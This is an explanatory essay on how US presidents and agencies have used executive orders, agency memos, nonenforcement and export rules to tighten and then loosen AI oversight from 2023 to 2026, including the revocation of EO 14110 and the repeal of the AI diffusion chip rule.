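# Executive power used to loosen AI rules and override state AI laws in the United States

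## Why executive action is fast, and the argument for using it on AI

The US federal executive, meaning the president and the agencies under the president, makes a good deal of policy without a new law from Congress. It has done so on artificial intelligence several times since 2023. President Joe Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 and signed an order against state AI laws that December. Orders in 2026 moved partly back towards oversight. Some of these steps added to the duties and oversight that AI developers and users face, and others reduced them.

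### The pacing problem and the pacing argument

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of ways to restrict dangerous AI models, Mark and Scher (2025) expect model designs and safety techniques to advance faster than an agency can write rules about them. What counts as a reasonable measure of capability or safety may change within months.

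Pierce (2026) argues in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* that, because of polarisation, Congress has lost the ability over the past 25 years to pass statutes with votes from both parties. A member who hints at compromise risks a primary challenge, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. In Pierce's account, a new president can hope for a few party-line statutes on taxing and spending in the first two years, and for little beyond short-term budgets after that. Pierce somewhat overstates the case, since the 2021 infrastructure act passed with support from both parties, but it would be hard to argue that Congress legislates within months. Presidents of either party therefore look for ways to act without Congress.

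The pacing argument starts from there:

1. AI changes in months.
2. Congress takes years to pass a statute, when it passes one at all.
3. The executive can act now, under powers that existing law already gives it.
4. So the executive should act now, with those powers, and not wait for Congress.

The conclusion follows only if it is also true that waiting does more harm than acting without Congress. The people who made this argument about AI defended that claim by citing risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

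Two publications from 2024 set out the case in detail. The more guarded, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), came from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. It considered a scheme in which government would track and license both the hardware for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the creation of those models, and would also license their release. Since legislation might be "many months or even years away", near-term oversight would have to rest on existing powers. The paper concluded that these powers could not deliver the whole scheme, and that a licensing regime of this size should not normally come from the executive without Congress. It ranked partial substitutes, some of which officials could use at once, while others would first need new regulations.

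The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, and the group Governing for Impact were blunter in their chapter *The White House*, writing that agencies "cannot and should not wait" to use the authority they have. But they described their proposals as a menu for discussion that needed further vetting.

The two lists of tools overlap heavily. Both include the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Both also include conditions on federal money. The Center for American Progress wanted the White House Office of Management and Budget to have agencies weigh an applicant's AI risks before awarding a grant. It also proposed a rule requiring federal contractors, who employ about one in five American workers, to test automated management systems before use and to tell employees about them.

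The paper acknowledged a legal problem with the second proposal. Courts had blocked Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors' employees, and one court had blocked his contractor minimum wage in three states. The paper argued that an AI rule would govern the employers' conduct, not the employees', and would cost far less than a wage increase.

Emergency powers were the most ambitious item. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who declares an emergency regulate or prohibit international transactions, provided the threat comes wholly or largely from outside the country. The Center for American Progress suggested exploring whether an American model might qualify because it was trained on foreign-made chips. Bullock and colleagues thought the government might use the act further, but was unlikely to use an older power, in the Communications Act of 1934, to shut down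 electronic devices. They expected more from export controls, which already covered AI chips.

The third premise is weakest on how much of this would survive in court. Mark and Scher think existing law could not support either a licensing scheme for AI models or a system for classifying AI research. Their main reason is the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress to settle a question of great economic or political significance. Bullock and colleagues agree that full licensing needs a statute. The premise is much safer for narrower measures, such as collecting information from companies or attaching conditions to funding where Congress has allowed an agency to do so.

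### The instruments

An executive instrument is any tool the executive can use without a new statute. The main ones vary in speed largely because they follow different procedures.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Procedure | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president, by signature | Customary review by the budget office and the Justice Department | Federal agencies; others only through a statute or the Constitution | A new order, a statute or a court ruling |
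| Presidential memorandum or proclamation | The president, by signature | Much the same, with looser publication rules for memoranda | As for an order | As for an order |
| Agency rule | The head of the agency, or a delegate | Public notice, comment and stated reasons; White House review if significant | Everyone the rule covers | A new rulemaking with reasons, a statute or a court ruling |
| Policy statement or guidance | An agency or the budget office | No notice and comment | Officials, at most; no new legal duties for the public | A new statement |
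| Nonenforcement | The agency that enforces the rule | An announcement | Nobody; the rule stays on the books | A decision to enforce again |
| Grant condition | The agency that awards the money | Usually no notice and comment; the funding statute sets the limits | States and others that accept the money | New terms for later awards, or a court ruling |
| Lawsuit | The Attorney General | A complaint in court | Nobody, until a court rules | Withdrawal or a final judgment |

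Executive orders follow a procedure set by an order that President John F. Kennedy signed in 1962. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report for Congress's research service, a draft first goes to the White House budget office, which circulates it to the agencies concerned, often through three or more rounds of comments. Justice Department lawyers then check its form and legality, another office checks it for clerical errors, and the president signs it.

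A president faces no penalty for skipping these steps. In 2017, Trump signed his first order restricting travel from certain countries with little or no legal review, according to press reports that Richards cites. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies make rules, doesn't apply to the president either, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under that act. A president therefore doesn't have to give the public notice, a comment period or a statement of reasons, though people harmed by an order can often sue the agency that carries it out.

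Rulemaking takes far longer. For a significant rule, according to Mark and Scher, a White House office reviews the proposal for up to 90 days before the agency publishes it. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment (180 for a complex rule), and review of the final text takes up to 90 more days. These steps can take up to 240 days, or 360 with the long comment period, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments.

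An agency that wants to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions must also get clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, a figure that seems to leave out the budget office's 60-day review at the end. The executive branch creates some of the delay itself. A 1993 executive order requires the two White House reviews, and a president could amend it, but statute requires the comment stage.

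The statute also has exemptions, which explain much of the table. Agencies can skip notice and comment for rules on grants, contracts, military affairs or foreign affairs, and for interpretive rules and general statements of policy. They can also skip it when they find "good cause", such as an emergency. A 2012 government audit found that agencies had issued about a third of their rules without notice, as Mark and Scher report. But courts read "good cause" narrowly, and one district court blocked the federal mask mandate for public transport partly because the agency had misused the exemption.

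### Undoing an order and undoing a rule

An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but the next president can revoke it at once without consulting anyone, unless Congress has written it into a statute. Richards gives the example of an April 1992 order by President George H. W. Bush that required most federal contractors to post a notice that employees did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in January 2009. Each did so within a month of taking office.

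A rule is harder to remove, and the leading case explaining why is about seat belts. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to phase in "passive restraints", either airbags or automatic belts, which work without the occupant doing anything. Its road safety agency estimated that they could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

After a new administration took office in 1981, the department reopened the question in February, delayed the requirement in April and later rescinded it. The agency explained that it had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them. Owners could easily detach most of those belts and leave them off, so the agency said it could no longer predict much benefit from a rule that would cost about $1 billion.

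Insurers sued, and the Supreme Court found the rescission arbitrary because the agency had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. Justice White (1983), writing for the Court in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*, rejected the carmakers' argument that dropping a rule deserves no more scrutiny than declining to make one. An agency that rescinds a rule is reversing its own earlier judgment, so it must give a reasoned analysis for the change, beyond what it might have to give if it had never acted.

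The same standard applies whether an agency adds regulation or removes it. White wrote that changing circumstances "do not always or necessarily point in the direction of deregulation". He allowed that an agency may find it easier to justify removing a rule, because doing so may avoid the costs of imposing one.

Four justices would have given the agency more discretion. Justice William Rehnquist wrote for them that a change of administration brought about by voters is a perfectly reasonable ground for an agency to reconsider its rules. Their view could still prevail. Pierce notes that the Court relied on the duty to explain a change of position as recently as 2025, but he thinks its present majority could make a good case for weakening that duty based on the text of the Administrative Procedure Act alone.

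Pierce also doubts that the duty to give reasons and evidence applies to the president, and he concedes that no statute imposes it. This matters more now that Trump has taken most of the important actions of his second term directly. By one count that Pierce cites, 137 statutes give the president power to act directly. Pierce worries that national policy will swing from one extreme to the other every four to eight years, and he wants courts to demand reasons and evidence from presidents as well as agencies.

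### Where the president's power stops

A president does not have to give reasons for an order but must have legal authority to issue it. The central case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from stopping production. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it.

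Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which Richards sets out. Jackson sorted presidential action by its relation to Congress:

- Where Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result depends heavily on circumstances.
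- Where the action conflicts with what Congress wants, power is at its "lowest ebb", and the order survives only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Truman's order fell in the weakest category of presidential authority because Congress had created other procedures for seizing industrial property and, in 1947, had rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes.

Grant conditions can fail in the same way. In 2017 Trump ordered agencies to withhold federal grants from "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. A federal appeals court held the order unconstitutional in *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018) because the power to spend belongs to Congress, and Congress had not let the president add that condition. That same year, the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on entry from certain countries because the immigration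 statute gave the president very wide discretion. So an AI order's strength depends mainly on the statute behind it.

State law raises a further difficulty. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme over state law, and the resulting displacement of state law is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (2023), from the Congressional Research Service, distinguishes several forms. A federal statute or regulation may displace state law expressly, or by implication when federal regulation fills a whole field, as it does in nuclear safety. State law may also give way because nobody can comply with both sets of rules, or because it obstructs a federal purpose. In every form, the main question for a court is what Congress intended, and courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety.

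*Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that Congress can preempt state AI laws by statute and that federal regulations can preempt them too, but that a president generally cannot do so alone. An executive order can tell officials to sue states, look for grants they might withhold, or begin work on a federal rule. *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (Brennan Center, 2025) found nothing in the Constitution that lets a president preempt state AI rules by order, and no delegation of that power by Congress.

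The Center for American Progress also called the December 2025 order a legally unjustifiable incursion on the states. A year earlier, it had urged the White House not to wait. These positions are consistent, since its objection was partly about legal authority. But a president can use the same speed to loosen oversight of AI or to tighten it, and the premises of the pacing argument don't establish which will happen. Does the argument assume, without saying so, that presidents will tighten oversight, and how strong is it without that assumption?

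## The revocation of the 2023 AI safety order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), he wrote that the "rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing" compelled the United States to lead. Opponents disputed his use of the Defense Production Act for the order's main demand on companies. Most of the order's 36 pages directed agencies to write guidance, hire people or send plans to the White House, and only a few paragraphs applied to private companies.

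### What the order required

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

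Companies had to report any training under way or planned, who held the finished model's parameters, and how they protected both from attack or theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws, and what they had done in response. Section 4.2 only required reporting. It didn't require a licence to train a model or give officials the power to block a release.

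The order set thresholds that applied until Commerce defined its own:

- For most models, the threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10²³.
- For computing clusters, it was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, with the machines in one data centre and linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Whoever owned such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

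A cluster running at exactly the threshold speed of 10²⁰ operations per second would need 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform the 10²⁶ operations in the model threshold. Training would take longer in practice because real clusters run below their theoretical maximum speed.

The order also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that develops technical standards, 270 days to write guidelines on building AI systems safely and on red-teaming them. Two days after Biden signed, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that NIST would set up an AI Safety Institute to carry out duties under the order. The order itself did not establish the institute, which would develop standards, evaluate the most advanced models and provide places to test them.

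A third part of the order dealt with the government's own use of AI. The White House budget office had 150 days to issue rules requiring each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and to follow minimum practices wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. These included checking data quality, looking for discrimination, telling people that the agency was using AI, and letting them ask a human to reconsider a decision that went against them. National security systems were exempt. But this part also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright.

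### What was in force by January 2025

The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information, as Norman-Diamond (2024) reported for Fox News. This was true, but it suggested a bigger system than existed, because Commerce had sent out only a single survey. According to the department's later notice in the Federal Register (2024), its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, issued the mandatory survey on 26 January to companies it had identified as developing or planning such systems. The bureau met its 90-day deadline two days early.

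The same notice proposed a rule that would have required companies to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months, and of any large cluster that they were acquiring. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. The proposal also raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, and left biological models to a separate survey.

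The thresholds would have covered few companies at first. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded them, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models. It estimated that compliance would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The bureau expected the number of companies to grow, though it could limit the growth by updating the thresholds.

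The public comment period closed on 11 October 2024. The bureau had not issued a final rule when Biden left office on 20 January 2025, so the quarterly reporting requirement never took effect.

Commerce may not have needed a rule. The Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and the bureau had already used a survey once. It could presumably have sent another every few months. But a rule would have covered companies that the bureau didn't know about, and it would normally have been harder for the next administration to remove.

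The rules for agencies got further. Shalanda Young, the budget office's director, issued them on 28 March 2024, 150 days after the order. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) cited the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act as well as the order. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply, so the minimum practices had been fully binding for 50 days when Trump took office. A second memo covered how agencies buy AI.

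Most of the rest of the order was voluntary or unfinished. Companies did not have to follow NIST's guidelines. The institute had signed memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the news report *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*, but the companies could have declined. The order also directed Commerce to propose requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, and agencies to work towards making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. Both measures would have needed further action before they bound anyone.

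### The removal, step by step

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through Executive Order 14148. The revocation is a single line in the Federal Register (2025), listed as item "(ggg)" between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Trump later counted 78 orders and memoranda on the list, in *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House).

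Trump's stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, the border and "climate extremism", and did not mention AI. If an agency had explained the repeal of a rule this way, a court following the seat belt case would probably have struck the repeal down, but the duty to give a reasoned explanation did not apply to the president. Supporters of the old order also had no obvious way to defend it in court, because Biden had included the standard clause that it created no legally enforceable rights.

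On 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which refers to Biden's order as already revoked (Federal Register, 2025). People sometimes mistake the new order for the revocation, which is easy to do because its opening section states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". The sections that follow revoke nothing.

The new order started a review. Three White House officials were to immediately review everything agencies had done under the old order and identify any actions that might obstruct a new policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind these actions, or propose to, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If an agency couldn't finish this at once, it was to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed in the meantime. This accounted for binding rules, which an agency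 would need time to repeal.

Section 3(b) of the first order directed two White House officials to review all actions taken under the 78 revoked documents, and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. The second order made this review specific to AI and gave the budget office 60 days to revise its two memos. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) is therefore not quite right to describe the first order as leaving agency actions alone and the second as starting to deal with them.

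The budget office replaced them on 3 April, ten days after that deadline. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, dates the new memo on agencies' use of AI to 3 April. Brookings gives 15 April, which can't be right, since the trade publication MeriTalk quotes a 7 April fact sheet about the new guidance.

The new memo changed less for agencies than its wording suggests. The budget office, or OMB, wrote that it "rescinds and replaces" Young's memo, but Brookings found that it kept the chief AI officers, their council, the agency governance boards and the inventories of AI uses. It merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, "high-impact AI". For those uses, agencies still had to test systems before deployment, assess their effects, monitor them and allow human intervention. They could still waive some of the controls, but now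 had to disclose any waiver publicly.

The new memo loosened the rules somewhat. It dropped election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent from the list of high-impact uses. More importantly, it gave agencies until April 2026 to comply, 16 months after the old deadline, so an agency that had not complied with the first memo was no longer late.

The new purchasing memo kept most of the old principles too, but it added a tighter rule that a vendor needed an agency's express permission before using that agency's unpublished data to train a commercial model. Brookings points out, though, that such memos govern agencies and bind contractors only once the terms are written into procurement rules or contracts.

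On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would stay inside NIST and evaluate AI capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

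The institute had a wider remit when Commerce announced it in 2023. The law firm Akin Gump listed reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy among the institute's tasks in *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Akin Gump, 2023). Lutnick included neither in the tasks he set out.

### The arithmetic of speed

The order stood for 448 days: 366 to its first anniversary, because 2024 was a leap year, and 82 more to 20 January 2025.

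| Date | Step | Days after Biden signed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Commerce announces the AI Safety Institute | 2 |
| 26 January 2024 | Commerce issues its mandatory survey | 88 |
| 28 March 2024 | The budget office issues rules for agencies' use of AI | 150 |
| 11 September 2024 | Commerce proposes quarterly reporting | 317 |
| 1 December 2024 | Agencies' deadline to follow the minimum practices | 398 |
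| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | 448 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump orders a review of everything done under it | 451 |
| 3 April 2025 | The budget office replaces its rules for agencies | 521 |
| 3 June 2025 | Commerce renames the institute | 582 |

These dates give the pacing argument some support. Within 88 days of the order's signing, the executive had a compulsory survey of AI developers under way, a pace Congress would have struggled to match. But creating a standing duty on companies took much longer. Commerce took 317 days to propose one and had not finalized it when the order was revoked.

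The order and the agency rules were both undone faster than they were written. Revoking the order took only a signature. Replacing the agency rules took 70 days from Trump's instruction, while writing the originals had taken 150. The presidents who revoked their predecessors' orders on union notices each did so within a month of taking office. Trump revoked the AI order less than a day after taking office, and no court or statute prevented it.

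Policies the executive makes quickly do not always disappear quickly. The budget office kept most of the agency safeguards, although it could have dropped them all, subject to the two statutes. But nothing protected Biden's order from a successor who disagreed with it.

### What survived, and why

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, predated the order, and Biden listed it among the steps taken before he signed. Revoking the order therefore left the framework in place. But the review covered NIST's companion guide on generative AI, which was clearly among the "actions taken pursuant to" the order because the order had directed NIST to write it.

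Voluntary testing survived. The old agreements did not depend on the order's power to compel reports, and Lutnick directed the renamed centre to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers. His statement neither cancelled the existing agreements nor promised to keep them. Congressional funding may have helped the institute itself survive. Congress had provided $10 million for 2024 specifically to set it up, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. A one-year appropriation doesn't oblige a department to keep an office open, but this one shows that the institute had support beyond the Biden White House. The Trump White House returned to model testing in 2026.

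The agency safeguards survived partly because revoking an executive order could not repeal the two statutes. Brookings also traces the approach to Trump's 2020 order on principles for trustworthy AI in government. So in 2025 the budget office was partly keeping a policy from Trump's first term.

The power to demand reports survived as well, but the instruction to use it on AI developers did not. An older order, Executive Order 13603, had delegated the Defense Production Act's information-gathering authority to Commerce, and it was not on Trump's list of revoked orders. The bureau's spring 2025 agenda still had the proposed rule at the "final rule stage", Export Compliance Daily reported that September in *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This may have been a leftover entry, since the rule named the revoked order as one of its legal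 bases.

### The administration's reasons and its critics

Trump argued that the old AI policies were "barriers to American AI innovation" and that the country needed systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". His order of 23 January gave no examples of companies held back by particular requirements. Officials were more specific about the government's own use of AI. In an announcement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The April fact sheet redefined chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

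The claim that the order created barriers is weak for the one duty it placed on developers. A single survey, followed by a proposal that would have taken 5,000 hours a year across the whole industry, could hardly have slowed companies with the money to train models large enough to be covered. Lutnick's complaint in June that "censorship and regulations" had limited innovators is hard to reconcile with the institute's standards, which were voluntary.

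The administration had a better argument about where the order might lead. Agencies were supposed to work towards mandatory security guidelines for critical infrastructure, and Commerce could lower the reporting thresholds. The reports would also have contained information the bureau called "extremely sensitive", a burden that an estimate in hours leaves out. Outside the administration, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. Such a threshold measures the size of a training run, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

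Supporters of more oversight had considered the reporting requirement modest but useful. In January 2024, Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called it "an important step" in remarks carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Aguirre argued that without it, companies were running "giant experiments" with almost no outside oversight, and hoped Congress would go much further. On this view, the revocation did real damage even though few models met the threshold, because the government gave up a way to learn about dangerous models before their release.

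Observers disagreed about the renaming of the institute. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the core mission was continuing under a new name. MacKenzie seems right about testing for cyber and biological risks, which remained among the centre's main tasks. Carvao is more convincing on the rest, because the published tasks no longer included discrimination and privacy, and an office set up to make AI safer now also had to oppose foreign rules.

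## Loosening by announcement: the chip export rule and a reopened settlement

The proposed reporting rule for AI developers never took effect, so the Trump administration had nothing to repeal. But the same office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had already issued a second Biden rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and AI models. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, cancelled an order it had issued against an AI company a year earlier. Neither agency held a rulemaking first.

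### The AI diffusion rule

BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. It set up a worldwide licensing system for exports of the most advanced AI chips. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes three tiers of countries. Exports to the first tier were exempt from licensing, license applications for the second were likely to be approved, and applications for the third, which included China, were likely to be refused.

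The rule also contained what *The Parting Blow*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, calls the first export controls on AI models. These covered the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced models. Companies had to treat certain training runs as a warning sign that weights might reach people who should not have them, and to check whether the destination required a licence.

BIS issued all this as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Companies had 120 days to prepare for most provisions and a year for a few.

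### Suspension by press release

The announcement came 113 days after Trump took office and two days before the deadline. BIS objected in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would stifle innovation, burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to formalize the repeal by regulation and to issue a replacement later. That day it also issued guidance warning companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips and about letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

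BIS posted two versions of the announcement, one that "announced" a rescission and one that "initiated" it. The second was more accurate, because the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations with its text unchanged.

This put exporters in an awkward position. "Either fix it or don't," Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told a government advisory committee that June, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). She would have advised companies to follow the rules as published. BIS repealed the rule 17 months later.

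| Date | Step | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule | 0 |
| 15 May 2025 | Original deadline for companies to comply | 2 |
| 26 February 2026 | BIS sends a final rule tied to the repeal to the White House for review | 289 |
| 13 March 2026 | The White House reports that BIS has withdrawn it | 304 |
| 12 May 2026 | Congress's audit office finds that the suspension was itself a rule | 364 |
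| 31 May 2026 | BIS clarifies which older controls still apply | 383 |
| 19 November 2026 | Formal repeal takes effect | 555 |

*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, reported the withdrawal in March. Miller & Chevalier noted that BIS then planned to finish the repeal by the end of the fiscal year in September. BIS missed that date by 50 days.

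### What replaced it

BIS included the repeal in a new interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which ended the worldwide licence requirement for chips. The new rule also removed the control on model weights and most of the rest of the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS replaced them with narrower controls. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already providing such computing power had 90 days to get a licence. BIS also required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion, but exempted American-owned companies there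 if exporters file reports.

The data-centre control addressed an old gap, since BIS had held from 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. In 2025, National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* had compared the suspension to throwing out a working toaster before buying another, because repeal would leave no export control on rented computing power. The 2026 rule is looser than the diffusion rule for most countries and for models, but its treatment of remote access is stricter than anything BIS had been enforcing.

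### Why the suspension was hard to challenge

Export controls are unusually hard to challenge in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, exempts export control from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act on rulemaking and judicial review. The Administrative Conference of the United States noted in 1991 that the predecessor statute contained the same exemption. So opponents of the suspension could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce the duty to give reasons from the seat belt case, and exporters could not have used it to challenge the diffusion rule.

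Nonenforcement is hard to challenge in other fields too. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. It left open whether courts could review a policy so extreme that the agency abandons its legal duties. Anyone suing in federal court must also show that they have personally suffered a concrete injury. Exporters had mostly gained from the suspension. Other people feared that China would obtain more computing power, but a fear shared with the general public is normally not enough to sue.

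Congress can also vote to cancel a new rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send each rule to both houses before it takes effect. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, whether the Act applied to the announcement. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the planned repeal was not yet a final action but the nonenforcement policy was. GAO found that the policy counted as a rule and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress.

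Commerce had replied that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO accepted that agencies may choose how and when to enforce a duty. It pointed to an earlier decision on the Department of Education's twelve-month suspension of penalties for missed student loan payments, during which payments remained due and interest continued to build up. Commerce, by contrast, had treated the diffusion rule as if it no longer existed for any exporter. It had also told GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which GAO took as evidence that the policy was more than an internal matter.

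GAO's distinction is sensible, but its decision had little practical effect. It came one day less than a year after the announcement, and GAO cannot order an agency to enforce anything. If Congress had voted to cancel the policy, Trump could have vetoed the resolution.

The decision drew attention to a risk for exporters. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case under the export statute. It could therefore pursue a June 2025 shipment until June 2030, more than a year after the current presidential term ends. Companies could argue that they relied on the announcement, but they had no rule to cite.

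### An older control becomes uncertain

The suspension also cast doubt on a restriction the administration wanted to keep. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer was a subsidiary in another country. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule had moved this requirement into the same section as the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters asked whether the older one still applied.

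BIS answered a year later that it did, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that by then Trump officials worried Chinese companies had used the gap to buy servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries abroad.

Stanciuc describes such purchases as legal. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that lawyers saw the guidance more as a clarification than a new restriction. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* also treats the suspension as a return to the 2023 requirement. On this reading, the purchases needed licences all along. But BIS also allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators to keep using their chips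 until further notice, so it did not try to reverse what had already happened.

A formal repeal would have avoided this confusion, because BIS would have had to rewrite the section containing both requirements, giving the 2023 requirement a clear place in the text.

### Was a badly designed rule reason enough?

The case against the diffusion rule's design is fairly strong. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes a BIS statement calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Biden's officials issued it in their last week in office, despite warnings from many American technology companies. The rule also placed new conditions on sales to friendly countries to stop chips leaking to a few hostile ones, and the 2026 rule targets that leakage more directly.

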